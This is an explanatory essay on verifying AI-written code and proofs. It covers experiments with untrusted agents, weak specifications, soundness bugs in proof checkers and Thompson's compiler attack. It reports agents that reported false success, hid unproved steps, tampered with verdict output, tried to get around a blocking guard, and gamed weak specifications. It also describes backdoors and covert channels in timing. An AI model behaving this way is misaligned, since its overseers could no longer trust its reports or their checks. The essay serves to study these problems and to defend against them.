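Most of the proofs show only that the code avoids certain errors while running, such as reading outside an array. In a program for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys, and all the proofs still passed. The mistake was discovered only when the program failed to exchange an encrypted message with an independent implementation.

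An agent that could not prove some proof obligations had the prover assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agents' instructions then banned the practice. The agents began excluding code from proof in many places instead. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so an automatic ban on it would not have worked.

### Building checkers with untrusted agents

Philipp's November 2026 experiment put much less trust in the agents and the provers. Agents running Claude models, mainly Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for a set of certificate checkers. One is the fast SAT checker described earlier. Others check answers from SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to arithmetic and other kinds of data, and from answer-set solvers, which search for combinations that satisfy a set of rules. For example, people use answer-set solvers to look for attacks on security protocols,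 so a false report that no attack exists could be dangerous.

The threat model allows any agent to be wrong or to game its objective, for example by weakening a specification, hiding an unproved step or reporting a false success. The design is supposed to hold even if an agent behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing, though the threat model doesn't assume that agents are pursuing a malicious plan. Solvers may give wrong answers, and certificates may be deliberately misleading. The threat model excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

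The process has four main safeguards:

- **Frozen specifications.** A person reviews each specification to see whether it expresses what people want, and reviewing agents look for counterexamples. After that, software blocks the agents that write the checker from changing the specification. They can report a problem with evidence but cannot fix it themselves.
- **Two checkers.** For nearly every certificate format, agents write one checker in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, which they verify with a tool called Verus. Different agents write the two, although those writing the Rust version can read the Isabelle definitions. Certificates about binary and floating-point arithmetic have only one checker.
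- **A list of what remains trusted.** Each product comes with a list of every unproved assumption and unverified part, with a reason for each. A tool compares the list with the code and reports an error if they disagree about the assumptions.
- **Independent reruns.** Evidence that an agent produces about its own work doesn't count. A separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean start and repeats every check before accepting the work.

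Verus accepts a program when the SMT solver z3 reports that no counterexample exists. The proofs of the new checkers were therefore circular, because they depended on a solver that the checkers were supposed to check. The agents modified z3 to produce certificates and ran the new checkers on them. The Isabelle checkers remove the circularity because they don't depend on Verus or z3.

The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. A person has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, or 4% of that total. But the trusted base also includes up to 9,800 lines of agent-written parsers, output code and enforcement tools that no person reviewed. It also includes the Isabelle kernel, the compilers and the part of Verus that reads Rust programs.

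### What the checkers accepted

Verifying 20 Rust packages produced 3,726 queries to z3, and the new checkers certified every answer. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the separate checker for binary arithmetic accepted the other 16. The checking took 22 minutes on a laptop, about as long as Verus took to verify the packages. Three of the packages were the new checkers, and the other 17 were examples by Philipp or an agent, so the result may not hold for other people's code.

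For answer-set programs, both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 solver runs. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof. Producing the proofs made the solver about 16% slower. Besides the faulty proof checkers mentioned earlier, the work uncovered faults in several widely used solvers.

### What the agents' own tests missed

One part of the system checks that Verus has translated its queries for z3 correctly. It failed four of the six independent reviews it went through before Philipp froze its specification, even though the agents' own tests all passed every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a false query that passed both the translation check and the certificate check, because two trusted programs read the same text differently. The agents fixed the fault and added a test that compares the two programs on millions of inputs.

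Reviewers also planted 18 errors in a trusted parser, and the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of those could have led to false results, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". After the agents added 101 tests, the suite caught all 18.

Philipp then tested the safeguards by attacking them. He first told autonomous agents to deceive the process, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. One had already tampered with the code that prints a checker's verdict, yet it claimed in its final report to have created nothing. Philipp therefore switched to a fixed catalogue of planted defects, which an agent wrote and ran openly.

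| Kind of defect | Planted | Accepted before fixes | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof that a formula has no solution | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Faulty translation of a query | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden unproved step | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tampering with the printed verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

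The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools and rules that enforced the process had six gaps. Frozen specifications were only partly protected, and the tool that looks for unproved steps had two blind spots. Nothing checked whether tests were meaningful, and nothing required agents to run the translation check, although they had been running it. The trusted code that prints verdicts was not protected from changes.

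In July, the main defences against agents that hid unproved steps were an instruction and a human reviewer. The November process improved on this by using software, but agents wrote that software too and did not prove it correct. In both studies, the errors got through where no proof applied.

### How far the results go

The experiment has one author, and nearly all of the agents ran the same model. The reviewers were independent in that they did not see each other's output, but they could easily have had the same blind spots. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair. He also notes that he cannot tell honest errors from gaming in his data, and that nobody can reproduce the agents' work exactly, though anyone can recheck the finished proofs.

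The planted defects cover only attacks that somebody thought of, and the last column of the table shows a rerun of the same catalogue the agents wrote their fixes for, so a new attack might still succeed. After the first fix to the code that prints verdicts, an outside reviewer came up with two more variants, and both got through until a second fix. The catalogue also left out backdoors that the specification would permit.

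The enforcement tools also run under the same user account as the agents they restrict, so an agent could disable them. During a routine clean-up, a guard blocked the obvious command, and the agent then tried another that the guard did not cover. A separate permission system stopped it. A company adopting this process could run the tools on a machine that the agents cannot access. Philipp leaves this to future work.

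## Does the specification say what safety requires?

Philipp's tools stopped agents from changing a specification after review, but the reviewed specification could still be wrong. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification requires too little, a useless or harmful program can meet it.

Suppose the company is tired of false alarms and asks for a monitor whose every alarm is justified. If $V_i$ means that payment $i$ broke the payment rule, the specification is

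$$\text{alarm at } i \implies V_i.$$

If a specification requires only that every alarm be justified, a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, because there are no alarms to justify. The proof takes one line, and any correct proof checker will accept it.

### Closing one gap at a time

The company can also require the reverse, that every violation raises an alarm. By itself, this would allow a monitor that raises an alarm at every entry, but the two requirements together are equivalent to the original payment formula. That formula doesn't specify when the alarm has to sound. Each row of the table adds to the requirements in the rows above it.

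| Requirement | A monitor that still passes |
|---|---|
| Every alarm is justified | It never raises an alarm |
| Every violation raises an alarm | It reports each violation a year late |
| The alarm comes within a minute | It also emails the company's accounts to a stranger |
| The monitor has no other output | It hides a card number in the timing of its alarms |
| Each alarm comes exactly one minute after the payment | It stays silent when the agent approves its own payments |

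If the monitor can pick any of the 60 seconds in a minute for each alarm, nine alarms are enough to send a 16-digit card number to anyone who sees when they arrive, because $60^9$ is slightly more than $10^{16}$. A small trusted program could prevent this by holding each alarm and releasing it exactly one minute after the payment.

Changing the monitor's code wouldn't fix the problem in the last row, because the payment formula requires a recent approval but doesn't restrict who can enter one. If the agent can approve its own payments, the monitor correctly raises no alarm, and the company needs another rule about who may approve them.

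Assumptions can also make a specification worthless. Suppose the producer writes the specification and adds the assumption that no payment exceeds 1,000, which looks like an ordinary input limit. No log that meets this assumption contains a violation, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every requirement in the table.

### A backdoor that the specification permits

Philipp describes a similar gap in his own verified checkers. For the SAT checker, the agents proved that

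$$\text{the checker accepts input } b \implies b \text{ contains a formula with no solution}.$$

Like the company's first specification, this one requires every acceptance to be justified but puts no limit on rejections. A checker that rejected valid certificates whenever the input contained a hidden trigger would still satisfy the theorem. So would one that copied every formula to an outside server, because the theorem doesn't cover other outputs.

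Philipp argues from the wording of the theorem and from what each safeguard inspects; he did not build either backdoor. The code scanner looks for unproved steps, so it would not flag an extra output. Only 14 worked examples and the benchmark runs test whether the checker accepts valid certificates.

Wrong rejections can do harm if a backdoor lets an attacker choose when they happen. If the company holds each payment until a checker accepts its certificate, anyone who knows the trigger could freeze payments on a chosen day. Staff might then start releasing payments by hand, and a bad one could go out with the rest. Philipp deliberately did not aim for completeness because a rejection never leads to a false result, but that reason does not rule out this kind of harm.

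Philipp suggests closing the gap by requiring a proof of completeness or an argument about leaks. A reviewer has to notice that these are missing, which can be harder than finding a mistake in an existing line.

Philipp found another gap by testing altered versions of the checkers. One version had two commands swapped, so it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It still passed verification because the theorem covered the checker's internal decision but not the message people would read. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of message.

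### Proofs of very little

AI-written code is often verified against a weak specification or none at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve three sets of Python programming problems, including HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises. The model wrote its programs in Dafny, and a tool then translated them into Python. The researchers counted the programs that Dafny accepted and how many of those had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

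| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs stop and obey the language's rules, but not that their answers are right.

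Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results more than the method itself. They copied their prompt from another team's published work, and its example listed expected outputs instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes those outputs during the proof and tests them only when the program runs. They used one family of models and did not compare prompts, so they cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

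A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful without referring to a separate specification. A postcondition that does refer to one can still require nothing, if that specification is always true.

Their own system, which produced Rust programs, required every component to refer to a specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. A weak specification could cause such a failure. In one of their illustrations, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets the specification. Some failures may have other causes, such as errors in the translation from Dafny or in the tests, and the figures do not show how many failures each cause produced.

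Programs that pass their tests can have faulty specifications too. On the second set of problems, Vempaty and colleagues checked the specifications of 1,316 programs that had passed both the proof and the tests. One check turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it rejects wrong answers. Only 535 of the 1,316 (41%) passed all the checks.

### Models that exploit weak specifications

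A model that earns rewards for satisfying a verifier can learn to exploit these gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a small model to write Dafny programs and rewarded it mainly for passing verification. On tasks held back from training, its average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 would mean every program passed.

Tan then read some of the programs. One task was a packing problem, but its specification only required a result of at least 0, so the model's program returned 0. That program gives wrong answers with a valid proof. Another task was to calculate the remaining area of a farm, and the specification included a function that did the calculation, so the model called that function. This program gives correct answers, so it would be harmless in use, although the task was a poor training exercise.

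Tan examined only five tasks in this way, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan then had a stronger model screen 2,334 tasks for specifications that were faulty or trivial, or that gave away the solution, which left 1,149. On these tasks, the small model's average reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The remaining tasks were also harder, which probably explains part of the difference. A larger model, which could make up to four attempts and read Dafny's error messages, ended with a success rate of 31%.

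Some models change the statement they are supposed to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes three tricks by models that were generating training examples for Verus, the Rust verifier in Philipp's experiment:

- They moved the required results into the program's assumptions.
- They told Verus to assume the result without proof.
- They put an endless loop just before the program returned its answer.

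The endless loop worked because a program that never finishes satisfies any postcondition. A monitor with such a loop would never raise an alarm. Verus now requires a proof that every loop ends. The researchers filtered out the other tricks automatically, and they warn that without a filter the models cheat more as training continues.

Software can detect this kind of tampering by comparing the specification before and after the model's work. This comparison would not have caught the program that returned 0 for the packing problem, because the model that wrote it left the specification unchanged.

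### Testing the specification first

It would be better to find a faulty specification before a model starts working on it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for coding tasks whose descriptions contradict their tests. Agents given such tasks rarely report the conflict, and often edit the tests or write code just to pass them. One agent removed a login protection that the description had told it to keep, because a corrupted test required the change. It then reported that all tests had passed.

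SpecGuard uses three AI agents. One reads the description and the existing code, and writes a specification in Lean without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into Lean. The last agent connects the two, and Lean checks a proof that no program $f$ can satisfy both:

$$\neg \exists f.\; \text{Spec}(f) \land \text{Test}(f).$$

The payment monitor's description might allow an approval that is exactly 24 hours old, while a test requires an alarm in that case. No monitor can satisfy both, and anyone can recheck the proof that they conflict.

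Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 real software tasks after corrupting the tests. SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and proved up to 51.1%, depending on the model. The table compares SpecGuard, running GPT-5.6 Sol, with a majority vote of five judgements by the same model.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Gave no verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
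| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Reported a conflict in an uncorrupted task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With this model, SpecGuard found no more conflicts than the vote. Its advantage is that when it missed a conflict, it usually gave no verdict, whereas the vote cleared the task. On 22 naturally occurring conflicts from public software projects, SpecGuard detected nine, gave no verdict on twelve and wrongly cleared one.

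Lean proves that the two formal texts conflict, but models wrote both texts. In a manual audit of 60 successful certificates, 52 were judged faithful to the original task, two weak and six spurious. SpecGuard also depends on the description being correct, and it only looks for contradictions. It would find no conflict if a specification for the packing problem required a result of at least 0, because that doesn't contradict the description.

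The verifier can look for weaknesses in a specification by testing it on programs known to be wrong. In Philipp's experiment, verification rejected 396 of 492 slightly altered programs. Some of the changes that passed were harmless, but others affected which valid certificates a checker accepted or which verdict it printed. The company could run a similar test with three bad monitors: one that never raises an alarm, one that always does, and one that raises it a year late. If the specification accepts any of them, it needs more work. This method finds only the gaps that someone thinks to test for.

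### Can people check the statement and leave the proof to machines?

Supporters of formal methods accept that specifications can be wrong, but expect people to be able to check them. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof takes hundreds of pages, but the statement is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A person can check that a formal version matches this statement, while a machine checks the proof. The person still has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

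The payment rule suits this division of labour because it fits on one line. Models can also help write specifications for small tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham had a model write specifications for 187 short programming tasks, and Lean proved 180 of the specifications equivalent to versions that people had written.

Even a short specification can be wrong. For example, 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications had errors. Larger projects also have longer specifications, and Philipp's experiment left about 5,100 lines for a person to review. Even widely used standards contain mistakes. Philipp reports a misplaced bracket in the standard for SMT solvers, and another passage that, read literally, gives a different result from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs.

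*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from programs to their effects on the world. A guaranteed-safe system would come with a safety specification and a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave. A verifier would then guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model, for example by proving it or by putting an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

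The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For the payment agent, a cautious model might treat every outgoing message as a possible payment instruction.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has an accurate enough symbolic description of the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, but their guarantee covered only faults in the code, not the landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson still thinks proofs about code are worthwhile. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also values formal verification as one method among several, but thinks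 many papers overstate what it can do.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products cannot harm people. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict the effects of a new virus precisely. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the actual proposals were narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

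Mike Dodds, who works on formal verification at the company Galois, doubts that precise specifications exist even for much ordinary software. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he writes that people know how to specify compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels, but not web browsers or word processors. Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format. Many PDF files break the standard, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way. Galois's specification matched neither what existing readers do nor what they should do.

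Dodds expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, leaving the lack of specifications as the main obstacle. "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," he writes. His clients often cannot say whether their system should allow some unusual behaviour, because they have never thought about it.

Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, responds in the discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys. He also suggests that an untrusted AI could supply designs with proofs, which trusted systems would check before using the designs. The untrusted AI would be the producer and the trusted systems the verifier, and this arrangement needs a specification of each design's goals.

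### Narrow rules and "do not deceive"

Another participant in that discussion says a program could come with a proof, for example, that it never writes past the end of its memory or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but sees no way to prove that a program will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To state that requirement precisely, someone would have to describe every way the program could affect the rest of the world.

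The supporters have the better argument when rules are narrow. Dodds says useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about, describe a clear boundary, have people's agreement, and change little over time. The payment rule does well on all of these criteria, but "no suspicious payments" does not, because two accountants could disagree about the same payment.

Narrow rules also leave out much of what safety requires. A DNA machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, but a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list will get through, just as repeated payments of 900 get past the payment rule.

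"Do not deceive" is much harder to specify. The company might begin with "the agent never sends a false statement". An agent that sends nothing satisfies this rule, like the monitor that never raises an alarm. For an agent that does send messages, the verifier would need a way to decide whether each possible statement is true.

True statements can also deceive. If someone asked the agent about the payment of 2,500, it might reply that it had looked for an approval before paying, which would be true even if it had found none. Dickson makes the same point about misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

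A better definition would be "the agent never sends a message intended to make someone believe something false". This is closer to what people mean, but formalizing it requires defining what the agent intends and what the reader will believe. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, which all have settled definitions. With deception, nearly all the difficulty is in the definitions, and a reviewer would have to check those as well as the short sentence that uses them.

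Miranda sees no reason in principle why values and feelings, even love, could not be described formally. Even if they can, a verifier would also need a way to find intentions and beliefs in a real agent and its readers. Miranda also doubts that people can delegate deciding what they want.

A world model does not remove the problem, because to limit the probability that a message deceives its reader, the model would have to predict how readers interpret messages, and the limit would be no more reliable than those predictions. The model could be designed to classify any ambiguous message as deceptive as a precaution, but it would then block much of what the agent needs to write.

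The company can instead require that the agent's monthly report list every payment in the log, with the correct amount and recipient, and nothing else. A short program can check this, and if the log is accurate, the check completely rules out one kind of deception. The agent could still lie in an email about why it made a payment. The company can add rules for other records, such as invoices and refunds, but proving that the agent follows them all would show only that those records are accurate.

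## Can the proof checker itself be fooled?

Even with the right specification, the company's only evidence that a proof is valid is that a program accepted it. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formal proofs have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

A producer that finds a mistake in the proof checker may need to use it only once, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the proof checker has accepted both $A$ and "not $A$", the producer can use them to prove that the payment monitor meets its specification, even if the monitor does not.

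1. $A$ is true, so "$A$ or $B$" is true.
2. "Not $A$" is also true, so $B$ must be the part of "$A$ or $B$" that holds.

These steps work for any $B$, so they also "prove" that a monitor that never raises an alarm is correct. A bug that lets a proof checker accept a false statement is called a soundness bug.

### Why proof checkers are small

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) contain a lot of code that helps people find proofs. Mistakes in most of that code are harmless, because a part called the kernel checks every finished proof and rejects faulty ones. The kernel itself has to be right, so its developers try to keep it short enough for people to read closely. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has about 400 lines. Lean's has several thousand, partly because it has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data. Several of the bugs described below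 involve those rules.

A short kernel that thousands of people have used for years probably has few bugs that affect ordinary work. Mathematicians rarely write the strange definitions that would expose the remaining bugs, but a strong producer can search for them deliberately. The kernel's source code is public, so the producer can study it, test millions of candidate definitions on its own copy, and send the company only the one that works.

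*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends stricter checks for "malicious" proofs than for honest ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### What AI models found in 2026

In March 2026, experts guided Claude Opus 4.6 in a search for soundness bugs. It found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs, and people using newer models found some of them in the summer of 2026. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the notes for the 22 July release, describes one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug had little practical effect, because an attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to cheat.

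Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate proof checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

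The disproof was false. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of a data definition. Nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, and the proof exploited both omissions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, and *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) announced a corrected release the same day. Nanoda's bug had been public for at least a week, and Bailey's current version no longer had it.

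Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had only recently become available.

More fixes followed in August. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists a dozen changes to the kernel. Two of them, including the Collatz fix, corrected soundness bugs that affected even the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from 21 August, removed three more ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models to search for them.

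| Release with the fix | Fault in Lean's kernel or the software under it | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | It skipped a check on part of a data definition | Yes, in an older version with a separate bug |
| 21 August | Its answer to a question depended on which questions came before | No |
| 21 August | It failed to reject certain malformed expressions | Yes |
| 21 August | A counter in its memory management overflowed | No, because nanoda doesn't use that software |

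According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three bugs from 21 August require deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who check only their own work. They matter for proofs from an untrusted source.

The fixes were fast, but the company would have been exposed until someone reported each bug. A producer that found one could keep it secret. The clean result in March was also weak evidence about what stronger models would find a few months later. Lean's record may look worse than other proof assistants' partly because so many people are searching Lean for bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

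### Faults in solvers and their checkers

Certificates from SAT solvers are much simpler than Lean proofs, but their checkers have also had bugs. Philipp compared existing tools with his verified checkers and found that three of the tools accepted a "proof" that a formula had no solution when it had one.

One of them, drat-trim, misread numbers that start with a zero. Suppose a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, which is easy to satisfy. If the file writes 10 as "010", drat-trim reads it in base 8, where "010" means 8. The formula then seems to require variable 8 to be both true and false. Another tool, lrat-check, accepted a final step even when the step's hints did not lead to a contradiction. Random comparisons turned up 229 such cases.

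Philipp also found faults in five solvers. Four, including z3 and clasp, sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. The fifth, Sundance, ignored certain commands in its input and so solved a different problem. It then supplied a valid proof for the different problem, which Philipp's verified SAT checker correctly accepted. The verifier therefore has to read the original problem itself and confirm that the proof is for that problem.

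Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both of its defects, and z3's developers had closed three reports, two with a fix. Drat-trim's developers had not yet replied. Someone had already reported the lrat-check fault to them, along with a proposed fix.

The Rust verifier Verus also has bugs. Philipp knows of three in the version he used. Because of them, Verus can accept a program that breaks its specification. The bugs affect the step that translates the program into questions for Z3. Z3 answers those questions correctly, so checking its answers doesn't expose the error. Philipp's own checkers don't use the affected features, and his results also have to pass a checker that doesn't depend on Verus.

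### Faults underneath the proof

The tests of lean-zip, the verified compression library described earlier, found bugs only where no proof applied. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. For the test described on kirancodes.me, the author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent would not assume the code had no bugs and give up.

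The runtime bug was a memory error. When a program asked for an enormous block of memory, the runtime's size calculation wrapped around to a small number, so it reserved a tiny block and the program could write far beyond its end. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug. The agent also found that the library's archive reader, which had no theorems proved about it, did not check the size a file gave for its contents, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory. The post compares these results with a 2011 test of C compilers, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

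A fault in a compiler can also produce a false proof. Lean can settle some questions by running compiled code, which is much faster than having the kernel work through the logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. In one extreme case, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This contradiction allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's genuine proof.

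Trail of Bits, a security company, found this bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days. The kernel was not at fault, and a careful user could have spotted the trick, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem and the list for this one included the result of the compiled code. But some serious projects rely on compiled code this way. Philipp gives the example of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, whose Lean proofs depend partly on the compiler.

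### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code. His method works like this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the change.
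2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the standard compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

Both source files now look clean, but people build each new compiler with the old one, so every new version still contains both changes.

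An attacker could use the compiler to target a proof checker instead of the login program. The compiler might add code that makes the checker accept any proof containing a certain number. A proof that the checker's source code is correct would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the compiled program that the company runs.

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose the company has a compiler $A$ and the source code $s$ that the supplier built $A$ from. The company also needs an unrelated compiler $T$, which can be old and slow.

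1. Compile $s$ with $T$. The result is a new compiler, $B$. Its machine code looks different from $A$'s because $T$ translates differently, but $B$ should behave as $s$ describes.
2. Compile $s$ with $B$. The result is another compiler, $C$.
3. Compare $C$ with $A$, bit by bit.

If $A$ is an honest translation of $s$, then $A$ and $B$ behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile $s$. The supplier built $A$ by compiling $s$ with an earlier copy of the same compiler, so that output, $C$, should be identical to $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's backdoor, $C$ doesn't, because neither $s$ nor $T$ supplied it. The comparison then fails. Wheeler used the test on GCC, a widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as $T$.

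$T$ doesn't have to be perfect, but it must not contain the same backdoor. The compiler also has to produce the same output every time, so it cannot, for example, insert the current date into its output. A match shows only that $A$ corresponds to $s$, and somebody still has to check $s$ for malicious code. If the company let the same AI model write both $A$ and $T$, it would have little reason to consider them independent.

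A verified compiler also guards against accidental bugs. The SAT checker cake_lpr has a proof that covers its machine code, because its developers used CakeML, a compiler that has itself been proved correct. Philipp's checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler, but it was about eight times as fast on the 29 certificates he gave to both.

### Do different checkers fail together?

The company could require several proof checkers to accept a proof. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in 1,000, and they failed independently, only one false proof in a million would get past both. The real protection is weaker than this for two reasons.

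Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini argued. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written to the same specification. They ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of inputs, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

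Lean's checkers have also shared mistakes. One of the bugs that Lean's developers fixed on 21 August also affected nanoda, which Bailey had written independently. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, ran 36 proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs in late November. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those accepted the same one. Judging by their names, those six include two pairs of closely related programs. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none of the 97. However, the site can only include tricks that somebody has already thought of, and developers can fix their checkers to pass its tests.

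Second, a strong producer chooses its proofs deliberately rather than at random. It can find a bug in each checker and write one proof that exploits them all, as the Collatz disproof did. If finding a bug in one checker takes 100 hours of computing, finding bugs in two might take 200 hours, plus the time to combine them. The second checker makes the attack harder, but not a thousand times harder.

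Extra checkers are still worth running, since nanoda stopped the false proofs from two of the three bugs fixed on 21 August. The company can also require every checker to accept a proof, though this adds some delay. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so requiring all 27 to agree would have revealed every failure.

Having AI models write the checkers makes it easy to add more, but the checkers may be more alike, especially if one model writes them all, as nearly happened in Philipp's experiment. He is less worried about the proofs because different kernels and solvers check them, but specifications, parsers and reviews don't have that protection.

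### Proving the checker correct

A proof checker can have its own proof of correctness. Kumar and others developed Candle, a version of HOL Light, and proved that it accepts only valid theorems. Their proof extends to the machine code because they used CakeML. The company would still have to trust the hardware, the proof's description of the hardware, and the proof assistant that checked the proof.

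Mario Carneiro leads lean4lean, a project to describe Lean's logic precisely and prove that a kernel follows it. The work isn't finished. The Collatz bug also affected lean4lean, because it copied the official kernel's treatment of data definitions and the proof did not yet cover that part. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

In October, Lean's developers released con-leche, a kernel that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). According to the theorem, everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain mathematical model built from set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its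 own consistency.

Con-leche is an example of a safety tool written by a strong, untrusted producer. Breitner and his colleagues don't have to trust Claude's code, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. But that kernel has had soundness bugs, so a dishonest producer might have exploited one to pass off a faulty new kernel as correct. Anyone can reduce this risk by rechecking the proof with other kernels. Like the theorem about Philipp's SAT checker, the theorem about Con-leche doesn't cover wrong rejections. The Arena's tests partly cover them, and there Con-leche accepted 144 of 150 valid proofs and declined to process the other six.

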